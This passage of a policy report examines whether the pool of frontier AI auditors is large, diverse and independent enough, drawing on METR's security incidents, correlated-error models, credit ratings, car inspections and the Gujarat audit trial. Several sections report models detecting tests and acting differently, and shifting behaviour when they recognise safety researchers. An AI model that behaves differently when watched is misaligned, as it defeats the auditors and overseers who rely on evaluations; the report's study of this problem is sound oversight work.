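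Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee frontier AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. If the pool failed the one-firm-loss test, revoking a large auditor's accreditation would leave some developers unaudited. Both the auditor and any developer that benefited from its leniency would know this.

### METR's two security incidents

METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses in August that could have become a serious test of this kind, although METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either.

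In March a researcher put an app for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app, largely written by AI, was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for the key it used to run AI models, and spent a large amount of the free credits a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and often produce misleading error messages. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and an outside security consultant confirmed METR's findings.

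The incident in May could have been much more damaging. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. The hackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. A bug made unpublished test results reachable, including some sensitive data that should not have been in the database. The attackers probed this opening in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. An independent researcher found it and reported it.

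METR's response shows how an auditor can become unavailable without losing any secrets. After the warning, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out the scope of the attack. Any assessment that needed that data would have had to stop. METR doesn't say how long the shutdown lasted. If the attackers had obtained confidential material, several developers might have suspended METR at the same time, since it had assessed four of them together that spring.

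This account comes from METR, which made minor wording changes after showing a draft to AI companies it works with. The account is still unusually candid. For example, METR admits that it took the faulty database connection offline and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

### The security cost of more auditors

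One objection to enlarging the pool is that every new auditor is another place to steal secrets from. How much this matters depends on how developers divide the work among auditors. Suppose each auditor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, breaches are independent, and a breach exposes all of that auditor's clients.

| Arrangement for eight developers | Chance of at least one breach a year | Average number of developers exposed a year |
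|---|---|---|
| One auditor serves all eight | 5% | 0.4 |
| Four auditors serve two each | 19% | 0.4 |
| Eight auditors serve one each | 34% | 0.4 |
| Four auditors all serve all eight | 19% | 1.5 |

Dividing developers among more auditors makes a breach more likely, but each breach exposes fewer developers, and the average number exposed does not change. Exposure rises when each developer gives its secrets to several auditors, as the Massachusetts proposal would allow for risk evaluations.

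The 5% is only an illustration, and small auditors may do worse. Good security has fixed costs, and an organisation with ten staff may not be able to afford a security team. If eight small auditors each had a 10% annual chance of a breach, they would expose an average of 0.8 developers a year, twice as many as one better-protected auditor would.

The harm from a breach also depends on what is stolen. METR's most sensitive category covers how developers design and train their models, release dates and internal incidents. It also includes keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. For embarrassing or commercially valuable information, the harm probably grows with the number of developers exposed, so splitting the work among more auditors adds little to the expected harm. For a secret that would help a foreign government build a dangerous model, a single leak might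 be enough to cause the harm. The right measure is then the chance of any breach, and the objection is much stronger.

Passing the one-firm-loss test requires auditors with free staff who could receive a developer's secrets if needed, but not every spare auditor has to hold those secrets in advance. A replacement auditor that starts without them will need longer to take over, so a developer that shares less beforehand accepts a longer gap in its audits if its current auditor leaves.

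## Diversity: whether auditors make the same mistakes

A second auditor can be ready to replace the first yet catch few of its mistakes. If both run the same tests and agree on where the dangers are, they will probably miss the same faults. Diversity here means a low correlation between auditors' errors, so that when one auditor misses a fault, the others are barely more likely than usual to miss it too.

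Having many audit firms doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes, because ten auditors that run the same flawed test will all make the same error. Varied backgrounds don't guarantee it either. A former physicist and a former accountant may notice different things, or they may both trust the same misleading document.

### Three auditors and one serious fault

Suppose three auditors examine the same developer, and each misses a serious fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

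Now suppose 30% of each auditor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a false statement by the developer. Each auditor's 20% miss rate then consists of 6% from the shared cause and 14% from its own mistakes.

> Chance that all three miss the fault = 0.06 + 0.14³ = 0.063, or about 6.3%

This is almost eight times the figure for independent auditors. Nearly all of it comes from the shared 6%, which extra auditors can't reduce.

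| Auditors | All miss it, independent errors | All miss it, 30% of misses shared | All miss it, 15% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Two auditors that share 15% of their misses do slightly better than ten that share 30%.

Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model and use it for equipment that can fail together, such as backup generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that the model assumes a shared cause disables every component in the group rather than only some. The NRC's own risk models use separate probabilities for two components failing together, three failing together and so on, but estimating these requires failure records that don't exist for AI auditors. The beta-factor model also gives every auditor the same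 miss rate, and the 30% used here is only an assumption.

A regulator could estimate the real overlap by planting known faults in a test system. Of 100 planted faults, about one would get past all three auditors if their errors were independent, and about six would in the example with a 30% overlap. This would work less well for very rare faults. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for software that has to be extremely reliable.

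The example also assumes that one auditor's finding is enough. If a regulator went with the majority, three independent auditors would let the fault through 10.4% of the time instead of 0.8%. If the fault were so subtle that each auditor missed it 70% of the time, a majority of three would miss it 78% of the time, which is worse than using one auditor. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) raised the same problem for software, asking whether adding versions of a program always helps or whether there is a best number. One well-supported finding should therefore lead to further investigation even if the other auditors found nothing.

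### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic experiment on shared mistakes tested N-version programming. In this method, several people separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write their own version of a program without discussing it with each other. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set of tests for each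 version so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the versions on one million new cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a program they already trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The published test statistic implies that this would have happened on about 126 cases, about a tenth as many, if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

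Varied backgrounds did not prevent shared faults. The students' earlier degrees included mathematics, astronomy and biology, yet every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Some of the mistakes were identical. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found that programs with apparently unrelated mistakes could also fail on the same inputs, because some inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. Two auditors with different weaknesses might likewise both be wrong about the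 same unusual model.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and some of his former students blamed the result on casual programming and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had not tested independence in their own experiments, and that a NASA-led study had confirmed the finding. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes that study, which used 20 programs by 60 programmers from four universities.

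Redundancy still helped. According to the reply, combining three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004% in the original experiment and from 0.6% to 0.02% in NASA's.

### The experiment repeated with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further cases, there were 429 in which at least two of these programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Majority voting among three programs still reduced average failures from 387 per million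 cases to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs from the same model gave 27% of the benefit it would have given if their errors had been independent, and voting among three from a mixture of models gave 44%. Using five programs instead of three made almost no difference. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. Many of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

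These experiments give good reason to expect that auditors will share mistakes even if they never communicate, because some parts of the job are hard for everyone. The exact ratios don't apply to auditing. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long in the 1986 experiment, and every programmer answered the same question. Auditors choose what to examine, can cover what others have left out, and can ask staff about an answer that looks wrong. But they have no trusted program to check their conclusions against, so a mistake they all make could go unnoticed for years.

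### What AI auditors have in common

Auditors can make the same mistakes because they use the same tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Among 17 text models, the rate of admission ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. Five auditors that used the same list of questions could therefore agree closely and all be wrong about what ordinary users would experience.

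Auditors of the same developer also depend on it for information. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspects that outsiders should produce only a fairly small share of the facts in a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training was overconfident, and all auditors that accepted it would have made the same error, however different their staff.

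Training and funding could have similar effects. Shlegeris credits conversations with Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano for most of his ideas on how types of assessment differ. The dispute over evaluators' ties is mainly about favouritism, but a small community can also pass on its blind spots. A foundation that cared most about biological weapons might lead all the auditors it funds to neglect other risks. The size of these effects is unclear.

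A model that behaves differently during tests can mislead every auditor. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme, in which leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real use. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Some testers write words into a model's earlier answers to see whether it will continue in the same way. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9–35% of such insertions that went against its preferences. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that someone else had written the text. Several auditors relying on this technique could all misread the result.

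### Models that recognise the user

An auditor's identity can also affect the result. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examined whether models treat people differently when they recognise them. The study mainly tested Claude in Claude Code, a programming tool that can include the user's email address in the text the model receives.

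The researchers varied only the user's identity. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. For each identity, Claude did four tasks of about 100 items each. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

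With well-known AI people, Claude was slightly less confident and a slightly harsher grader than with the public:

- Its confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points.
- Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points in the dilemmas and 10 points on borderline requests.

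Claude's refusal rate hardly changed. Differences between individuals were much larger than the averages suggest. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in the dilemmas fell by 5 points, and it was suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, Claude's suspicion rose by 14 points. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects.

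The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. The researchers compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from six families. When she was the user, 22 models reported lower confidence in the dilemmas, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. On the Chinese model GLM-5.2, other people had the largest effects. An invented person with a Redwood Research email address came second, which suggests that working for a known safety organisation is sometimes enough to produce the effect.

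An auditor would rarely notice this by reading a model's reasoning. In the main Claude experiments, the reasoning explicitly mentioned recognising the user in only 0.8% of trials.

Several evaluators known for safety work could therefore all see behaviour that differs from what the public gets. So far the differences are mostly small, and the study used short, fixed prompts instead of measuring performance on critical tasks. The researchers also found no effect in a small pilot where the model judged whether transcripts showed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). Auditors could run tests under ordinary names, but tests with only invented users would miss behaviour that appears with real, powerful people.

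Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen.

### Several evaluators, one model

Anthropic and two outside research organisations evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the model often understood that it was being tested, and the evaluators called one test of political sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) "somewhat clumsy". The evaluators' agreement makes it more credible that the model recognised tests, but it is weak evidence that they would catch each other's mistakes, because they reported together in Anthropic's own document.

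A better comparison would have each auditor record its findings before seeing anyone else's. The overlap could then help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one auditor finds eight faults, another finds ten, and four are on both lists. If their errors are independent and all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 4 = 20. They have found 14 between them, so about six remain. If they had used the same test and all eight of the first auditor's faults were on the second's list, the formula would give a total of ten, with none left to find. Correlated errors therefore make auditors miss more faults and make their work look more complete.

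OpenAI's four embedded assessors each have a different assignment, so they don't provide this kind of comparison. Dividing the work lets them cover more of the company, but it may leave only one outside auditor looking for a fault in a given area. In the example, that auditor would miss it 20% of the time.

### The costs of variety

Varied methods make results harder to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, attributes this to the lack of technical standards for evaluations. It distinguishes repeating a developer's tests from examining the same safety claim with different methods. Repeating a test can expose a coding error or a result that depends on a small change in wording, but everyone who repeats it uses the same design, including any flaws. Auditors could run a small common set of tests so that their results can be compared, and spend most of their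 time on their own methods.

According to Shlegeris, METR deliberately made its assessment of four developers very hard to use for ranking them. He argues that rankings can pressure companies to improve, but that they also discourage companies from sharing unflattering information.

Variety can also become an excuse for lowering standards. Officials who distrust the existing evaluators might want to add people with different politics or professions, and the example partly supports them. Two auditors that share 30% of their misses both overlook a fault 8% of the time, and adding a third of the same kind lowers this to 6.3%. Adding an outsider who misses 78% of faults instead would lower it to 6.2% (78% of 8%), provided the outsider's errors were completely unrelated to theirs.

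But this calculation ignores false alarms. An unqualified auditor might raise so many that the developer and the regulator stopped listening, even to its few correct findings. A newcomer's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent of other auditors' errors, because it would rely on the same company for documents. Political variety could help when auditors judge which social harms deserve attention or how much risk is acceptable, but it seems unlikely to help them find a security flaw in a company's network. Every auditor should therefore meet the same minimum standard of competence before variety counts in its favour.

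### Why AAL-4 requires separate teams

AAL-4 audits must withstand a developer with plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat, so they need teams with no shared dependencies. AAL-3 auditors still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 may eventually be needed to verify safety agreements between the United States and China.

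A shared weakness is much more dangerous when someone is trying to exploit it. In the three-auditor example, the common cause occurs by chance 6% of the time. A developer that knew all three teams relied on the same logging software could corrupt it deliberately, and all three might then miss the fault every time. If each team had its own tools, specialists and sources of information, the developer would have to deceive each one separately. Selecting the teams independently also makes it harder for one lenient official to choose them all.

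Audit teams cannot be completely separate, because they all examine the same company. They could also all depend on the same cryptographic method, and an undiscovered flaw in it could compromise all their audits at once.

Separate teams also need more people, because a biosecurity specialist who worked for several lead auditors would bring the same mistakes to every audit. The eight developers in the earlier example needed ten such specialists, and they would need twenty if two separate teams each did the full biosecurity work.

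## Whether more competition makes audits better

Even a large pool of auditors with different strengths could produce lenient audits, because developers mostly choose their own auditors. Each new auditor gives a developer another chance to find a lenient one. This practice, usually called auditor shopping, is the main objection to enlarging the pool.

The objection assumes that a developer chooses its auditor, prefers a favourable report to an accurate one, and can tell which auditors are lenient. Such a developer could get a more favourable report by choosing a lenient auditor, even if every auditor were honest, because honest auditors differ in how strict they are. The problem gets worse if auditors gain by keeping a client and lose little when someone discovers their leniency, since strict auditors then have a reason to become more lenient. The gain need not be money, because an unpaid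 evaluator may want to keep its access.

The argument fails if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor. It also fails if the developer wants to know the truth, perhaps because it fears a disaster, or if its insurers and customers know which auditors are strict and trust only those. It is much weaker if a lenient auditor is likely to lose its licence.

Who decides which reports are published also matters a lot. Suppose, as before, that each auditor misses a serious fault 20% of the time and that their errors are independent. If a developer could consult several auditors and publish only a favourable report, the fault could stay hidden even if just one of them missed it. If every report had to be published, the fault would stay hidden only if all the auditors missed it.

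| Auditors consulted | Chance of a clean report if the developer picks which to release | Chance that every report is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |

If auditors tended to make the same mistakes, both columns would be closer to 20%. A developer would not go through five full audits to find a lenient auditor, but it could learn a lot about how lenient each one is from small trial projects, or by asking each what it would want to examine.

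US policy currently leaves room for developers to shop for both an auditor and a narrow scope. A White House accord of 29 September calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but, according to Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. She also warns that an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement.

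### Credit ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It gained more ground in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved under different amounts of competition.

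Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and investors learned less from those ratings about the value of bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

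Becker and Milbourn think this result arose because competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which weakened its reason to protect that reputation. Shopping for ratings doesn't explain the result, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public US corporate bonds whether or not the company pays, so a company couldn't avoid a poor rating by going to Fitch. If Becker and Milbourn are right, publishing every report would help less than the table suggests, because competition could make all the auditors more lenient.

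Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so the causal claim is open to dispute. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's market share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, which makes some other explanations less likely. But the effect of competition varies between markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

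Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that competition made share analysts better. Investors indirectly pay for the forecasts they use, and they soon see whether those forecasts were right. Frontier AI audits are more like bond ratings, because the audited company controls the auditor's access and often its pay, and a disaster that the auditor should have foreseen might come years later or never. Reputation alone is therefore unlikely to keep AI auditors strict.

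### Car inspections

Many governments let private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, while other people breathe most of the pollution. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less.

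Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this rise means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through.

Several details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers:

- Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
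- The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate.
- Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.
- New garages responded to nearby competitors at least three times as strongly as established ones.

The last result is a warning about new AI auditors, which may have no other clients and little reputation to lose.

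The New York study provides little evidence about markets with one or two inspectors, because most drivers there already had plenty of garages to choose from. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied such markets in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area. About half of the more than 50 local markets had a single firm. They compared results before and after a new firm entered, using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

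When a competitor arrived, the overall pass rate at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions test rose from 90% to about 95%, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Firms became more lenient at least two quarters before the new competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution at monitoring stations in these markets then rose by about 20%.

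This is the closest of these cases to frontier AI because there were so few inspectors. If AI auditing followed the same pattern, most of the harm would come from giving a developer a second auditor to choose from, and very little from adding a sixth. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against letting developers choose their auditor than against increasing the number of auditors.

The Chilean study found no effect on traffic accidents, even though firms also passed more cars on safety. One explanation in the study is that drivers learned about the faults anyway and repaired them or drove more carefully. AI developers might likewise act on a private warning that someone could steal their models, regardless of the official report. Shopping for lenient auditors would be a bigger problem for risks that fall mainly on people other than the developer.

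### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent shopping comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must have a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around two cities. About half kept the existing system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For two years, the others had different rules:

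- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, against an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

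Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The usual safeguards hadn't been enough under the old system. Gujarat already recertified audit teams every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could ban auditors for false reports. But the regulator barely reviewed the reports it received.

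The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor.

These rules would be difficult to copy for frontier AI because there are so few clients. The eight developers in the example have 32 engagements a year in total. Checking 20% of them would mean six or seven checks, and if five auditors shared the work, each would be checked only once or twice. That is too few to tell whether an auditor was lenient or just unlucky. Repeating a fifth of the work would also take 333 person-weeks, or about 16 more staff.

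AI faults are also harder to confirm. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place, typically ten days later. No instrument can measure whether a model would deceive its developer. A second auditor could still check whether the first ran the tests it reported and whether the company's records support its conclusions. But paying auditors to agree with a checker on matters of judgement would encourage them to repeat the prevailing view, so their mistakes would become more alike.

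Truthful reports also worked in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst polluters, sometimes by having their electricity cut off. An accurate AI audit might change much less if nobody acted on it.

### Standard contract terms

The easiest reform is to use the same contract terms for every audit. Developers and evaluators now negotiate most agreements privately, and a developer can hire whichever evaluator accepts the least access or the tightest limits on publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms on access, independence and reporting to prevent this.

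In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also calls for each developer to bring in several evaluators and let them explain publicly where they disagree, which would make it harder for the developer to release only the most favourable opinion. METR and Transluce helped to found the forum, so some of the organisations that do this work are helping to set its terms.

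Even with standard terms, the developer would still choose its auditor, and it could offer five auditors the same contract and hire the most lenient. Developers could reveal some of this by publishing the name of every auditor they hired, including any whose work they ended early. Readers might ask why a strict auditor had left. Standard terms could also become outdated, and a mistake in a contract that everyone used would limit every audit in the same way.

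### A body that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees, and assign them to audits. The proposal is similar to the Gujarat model. A developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for being strict, and new auditors could get work without first persuading a developer to hire them.

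But the fees would be optional, so a developer that wanted a lenient audit could stay out unless a law or its customers required it to take part. The clearinghouse might therefore hesitate to assign strict auditors to the developers that provided most of its money. Compulsory fees would avoid this problem.

Developers would also want the right to refuse an auditor with poor security, but this could let them shop for auditors again, especially in a small pool. If only two auditors were eligible, a developer could choose one by rejecting the other. A developer that refuses an auditor should therefore have to give a reason that the clearinghouse can check.

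Assignment would also remove one reward for good work, because auditors would get clients even if they did only the minimum. The clearinghouse could send more work to auditors that did well in checks, but only if it had a reliable way to measure quality.

The clearinghouse would itself be a single point of failure. If it ran out of money or a court suspended it, nobody could assign auditors, even if many were available. Political control is another danger. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have increased partisan influence on federal agencies, yet its plan gives the government direct oversight of audit firms.

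Congress could limit the damage by giving accreditation and assignment to separate bodies. Existing audits could continue during a shutdown, and a published list in random order could determine which auditor took the next one. Assignments would be more predictable than with a fresh draw, but developers would still have auditors.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund run by an independent nonprofit, partly to reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. The fund would also approve evaluation methods, which could improve the work of weak auditors. But approving too few methods would push auditors towards the same tests.

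Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to want accurate findings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has little reason to investigate a catastrophe that its policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model yet because there is so little evidence comparing the options.

### An auditor of auditors

The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Besides revoking accreditation, it would set standards, inspect audits and fine auditors. The government would have final approval over its standards, but the body could attract experts by paying more than a government agency. It might test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

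Such a body could penalise auditors for leniency, but developers could still choose and pay them, as companies do under the American accounting board. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the 2002 law that created the board didn't require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to ban auditors achieves little unless someone regularly checks their work.

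These checks would need people with the same scarce skills. If the body hired ten of the 79 audit staff in the example, the utilisation of the rest would rise from 80% to 91%. The body could borrow staff from one auditor to inspect another, but they would be judging their employer's competitor.

To prevent capture, Brundage and colleagues want the board to include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and they want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove members. Sharing this power would make it harder for one government to exclude an auditor for political reasons, though the governments might disagree and leave seats empty.

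An accrediting body that stopped working would do less immediate harm than an assigning body, because auditors could keep their accreditation for a while. A mistake in its standards could be worse, since every auditor might follow it. Several accrediting bodies would reduce both risks, but auditors could then choose the easiest one. Common minimum standards would give them less reason to do so. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that California had passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, so a federal body might not be the only accrediting body in the United States.

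### What this means for the size of the pool

If developers keep choosing and paying their auditors, a larger pool will still shorten queues and protect against the loss of an auditor, but competition probably won't make audits stricter. Keeping the pool small wouldn't do much to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. The Chilean results suggest that most of the harm comes when a second auditor is added, and a pool of one would fail the one-firm-loss test.

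Extra auditors are more valuable if an independent body assigns and pays them. Suppose a developer may reject one auditor for a good reason, and the body then draws at random from at least two others. The auditor that isn't drawn can check the work of the one that is. Each developer therefore needs three eligible auditors. If conflicts of interest rule out two more, the pool needs five, or six if the system must still work after any one leaves. The checks would raise the number of audit staff needed for the eight developers in the example from 79 to about 95.

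## How to judge whether capacity is sufficient

Even 95 audit staff would be too few if one developer had no auditor it could use, or if every auditor relied on the same biosecurity expert. Capacity is sufficient only if the pool passes several tests at once:

- Auditors finish every required audit on time and at the stated depth.
- Every developer has at least two eligible auditors with free staff.
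- The other auditors could do all the required work if any one auditor left.
- Every specialism has a second provider in a different organisation.
- The quality of audits holds up as their number grows.

A very good result on one test doesn't make up for failing another. In the earlier example with eight developers, five auditors with 16 staff each could barely cope with losing one of the five, and could not cope with losing a freelance biosecurity expert they all shared. Hiring 20 more people to test model behaviour would lower utilisation to 63%, but the auditors would still depend on that one expert.

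Officials have to check the test of two eligible auditors for all developers together, because several may be counting on the same people.

### Why completed audits prove little

The share of required audits that finish on time is the easiest figure to collect, but auditors can reach 100% without enough staff. Suppose the pool has 40 audit staff instead of 79, and they can supply only 1,056 of the 1,664 person-weeks the eight developers need each year. The auditors could turn work away or finish late, but they could also shorten every job by 37%. An annual audit would then get 56 person-weeks instead of 88, a risk evaluation would get 25 instead of 40, and all 32 reports would arrive on time.

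Utilisation might not reveal the shortage either, because shorter audits reduce measured demand and make the pool look large enough. If the auditors also kept a fifth of their time free, an annual audit would get about 45 person-weeks, and utilisation would look healthy at 80%.

An honest auditor who is short of time might still interview four people instead of ten, or accept a company's first answer to a difficult question. Francis, Mehta and Zhao found that an audit office's other work suffers after it gains a major client, which suggests that this happens in practice.

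A shorter audit isn't always worse. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report took ten weeks and the next took three, perhaps partly because METR already knew what to ask. To tell faster work from shallower work, a regulator would need to know what the auditor planned to do and what it left out. It would also need a second team to repeat some audits. Auditors could help by recording the planned scope before they start and listing in the final report everything they left out.

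### Medical devices in the European Union

Lawmakers can also improve the on-time figure by moving the deadline, as the EU did for medical devices. In 2017 it adopted a stricter regulation, under which manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has approved to check devices. Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and few did so quickly. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) counts 18 approved bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

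The EU first postponed the start of the new rules from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 at the latest to replace them. In March 2023, when certifiers were overloaded and many manufacturers were unprepared, the EU extended this deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Manufacturers qualified only if they applied by May 2024 and signed a contract with a certifier by that September. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* notes that certifiers had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed.

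The official surveys count applications and certificates since the regulation began. The February figures come from *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. The October figures come from the consultant Chen (2026), who counts 51 active certifiers.

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 16,312 |
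| October 2025 | 33,175 | 17,549 | 15,626 |

Chen reads the October gap as evidence of acute stress. But over those eight months certifiers issued 5,372 certificates and received 4,686 applications, so the gap shrank slightly. The gap also includes refused applications, which numbered 650 by February. Still, at about 670 certificates a month, certifiers would have needed almost two years to clear the backlog even if no new applications had arrived.

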